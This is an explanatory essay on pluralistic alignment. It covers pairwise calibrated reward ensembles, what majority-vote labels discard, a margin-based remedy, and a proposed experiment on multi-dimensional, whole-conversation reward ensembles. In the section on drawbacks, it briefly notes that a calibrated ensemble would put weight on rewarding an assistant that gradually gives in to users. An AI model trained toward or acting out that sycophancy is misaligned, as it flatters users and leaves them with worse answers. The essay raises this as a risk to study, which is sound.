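To keep the spread of opinion, Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train an ensemble whose members are supposed to disagree. If 60% of raters prefer a patient lesson to a quick one, then reward functions with 60% of the total weight should also rank the patient lesson higher. For reward functions $r_j$ with weights $w_j$, the ensemble's share is

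$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big].$$

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if the average squared difference between $\hat p$ and the raters' share is at most $\varepsilon$.

A single Bradley-Terry model can also predict the 60%, by giving the patient lesson a score 0.41 higher. But training a policy on that score doesn't preserve the 60/40 split. If the starting policy gives both lessons equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy gives the patient lesson 98% of the time. With a calibrated ensemble, developers can train a policy for each reward function. They can then show users several answers, let users choose a policy, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight.

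In principle, a fairly small ensemble is enough to approximate the share of raters who prefer a reply. If we draw $k$ raters at random and use their preferences as the reward functions, the share of them who prefer the reply has a variance of $p(1-p)/k$, where $p$ is the share among all raters. This variance is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one such draw must do as well as the average, so some ensemble of five has a squared error of at most 0.05, and some ensemble of 25 at most 0.01, however many raters there are.

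Finding such an ensemble is harder because nobody observes a rater's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient general method can find a perfectly calibrated one unless P = NP. In practice, they train reward models one at a time. They train each new model on the gap between the raters' shares and the current ensemble's, then recalculate all the weights.

They tested this on four datasets with up to eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B. Ensembles of two to four were usually better calibrated than any single ranking could be, and the gains levelled off at about six models. A single ranking is easy to beat, since it has to predict 0% or 100% for every pair and so has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60–40 split. The ensemble members ranked new replies quite differently from one another, but the team didn't train policies on the reward models.

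An ensemble's members need not correspond to real groups of people. If half of the raters prefer patient lessons and, on a separate question, half prefer formal lessons to casual ones, these shares don't determine whether the same people hold both preferences. The members that prefer patient lessons could also prefer formal ones in one ensemble and casual ones in another, and both ensembles would be perfectly calibrated on these two questions.

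### What averaging throws away

A majority label is the same for a 51–49 vote as for a 99–1 vote. In MultiPref, one of the four datasets, about four people judged each pair, and the more popular reply received 63% of the votes on average. Majority labels would therefore discard more than a third of the votes.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this loss in a reward model trained on single choices. For 150 pairs of replies, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each reply. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but only at 0.57 when it had several.

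Their remedy is to have a language model judge each training pair ten times and to require a larger score gap when its answers agree. An 8–2 split sets a margin of 0.6, and a 5–5 split sets no margin. This raised the correlation for prompts with several correct answers to 0.63 and hardly changed the other correlation. The improvement is modest, and repeated samples from one model are a questionable substitute for judgments from many people, because they measure that model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with how much people differ.

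Keeping the spread has drawbacks too. If 30% of raters prefer an assistant that gradually gives in to them, a calibrated ensemble will put 30% of its weight on rewarding that behavior. Halpern and colleagues note that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than one that accurately reflects public opinion.

A calibrated ensemble also can't be used to measure uncertainty, because its members are meant to disagree. If a developer took the minimum of their scores, a low score from any one viewpoint would decide the result. A developer who also wanted cautious scores would need several models for each viewpoint. With four viewpoints, three models per viewpoint and two dimensions, each conversation would have 24 scores.

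### The missing experiment

None of these studies, or the earlier ones on ensembles or whole-conversation rewards, trains an ensemble of multi-dimensional reward models on whole-conversation labels and then optimises a policy against it. Such a study may exist, but we have not found one. Several teams have tested parts of the combination.

| | Several models per target | Several dimensions | Whole-conversation labels | Policy optimised |
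|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Shani, Lang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DMoERM's role-play experts | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| MTDEval | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The missing experiment would start with pairs of complete conversations that share an opening request and then develop freely with a simulated user. At least five people would rate each conversation for helpfulness and consistency and mark any replies that contradict each other. The researchers would keep every rating so they could later separate missed contradictions from differences in taste.

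They would then train five reward models with two outputs each, ideally starting from different pretrained models. They would also train a matching set on final-turn pairs to measure how much the whole-conversation labels contribute. Finally, they would train separate policies on a single reward model, on the plain mean, and on each order of combination from the island example, saving checkpoints at the same KL divergences.

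New raters would compare the finished conversations, and a separate test would count contradictions between distant turns. If raters prefer one policy's conversations 55% of the time, about 400 comparisons would distinguish that from chance. At the pace of Finch and colleagues' annotators, these would take about 29 hours per pair of policies, though longer conversations would take longer.

The most informative measurement would be whether the ensemble members' consistency scores spread apart as contradictions become more common in training. If they don't, it hardly matters whether the scores are combined across models or across dimensions first.
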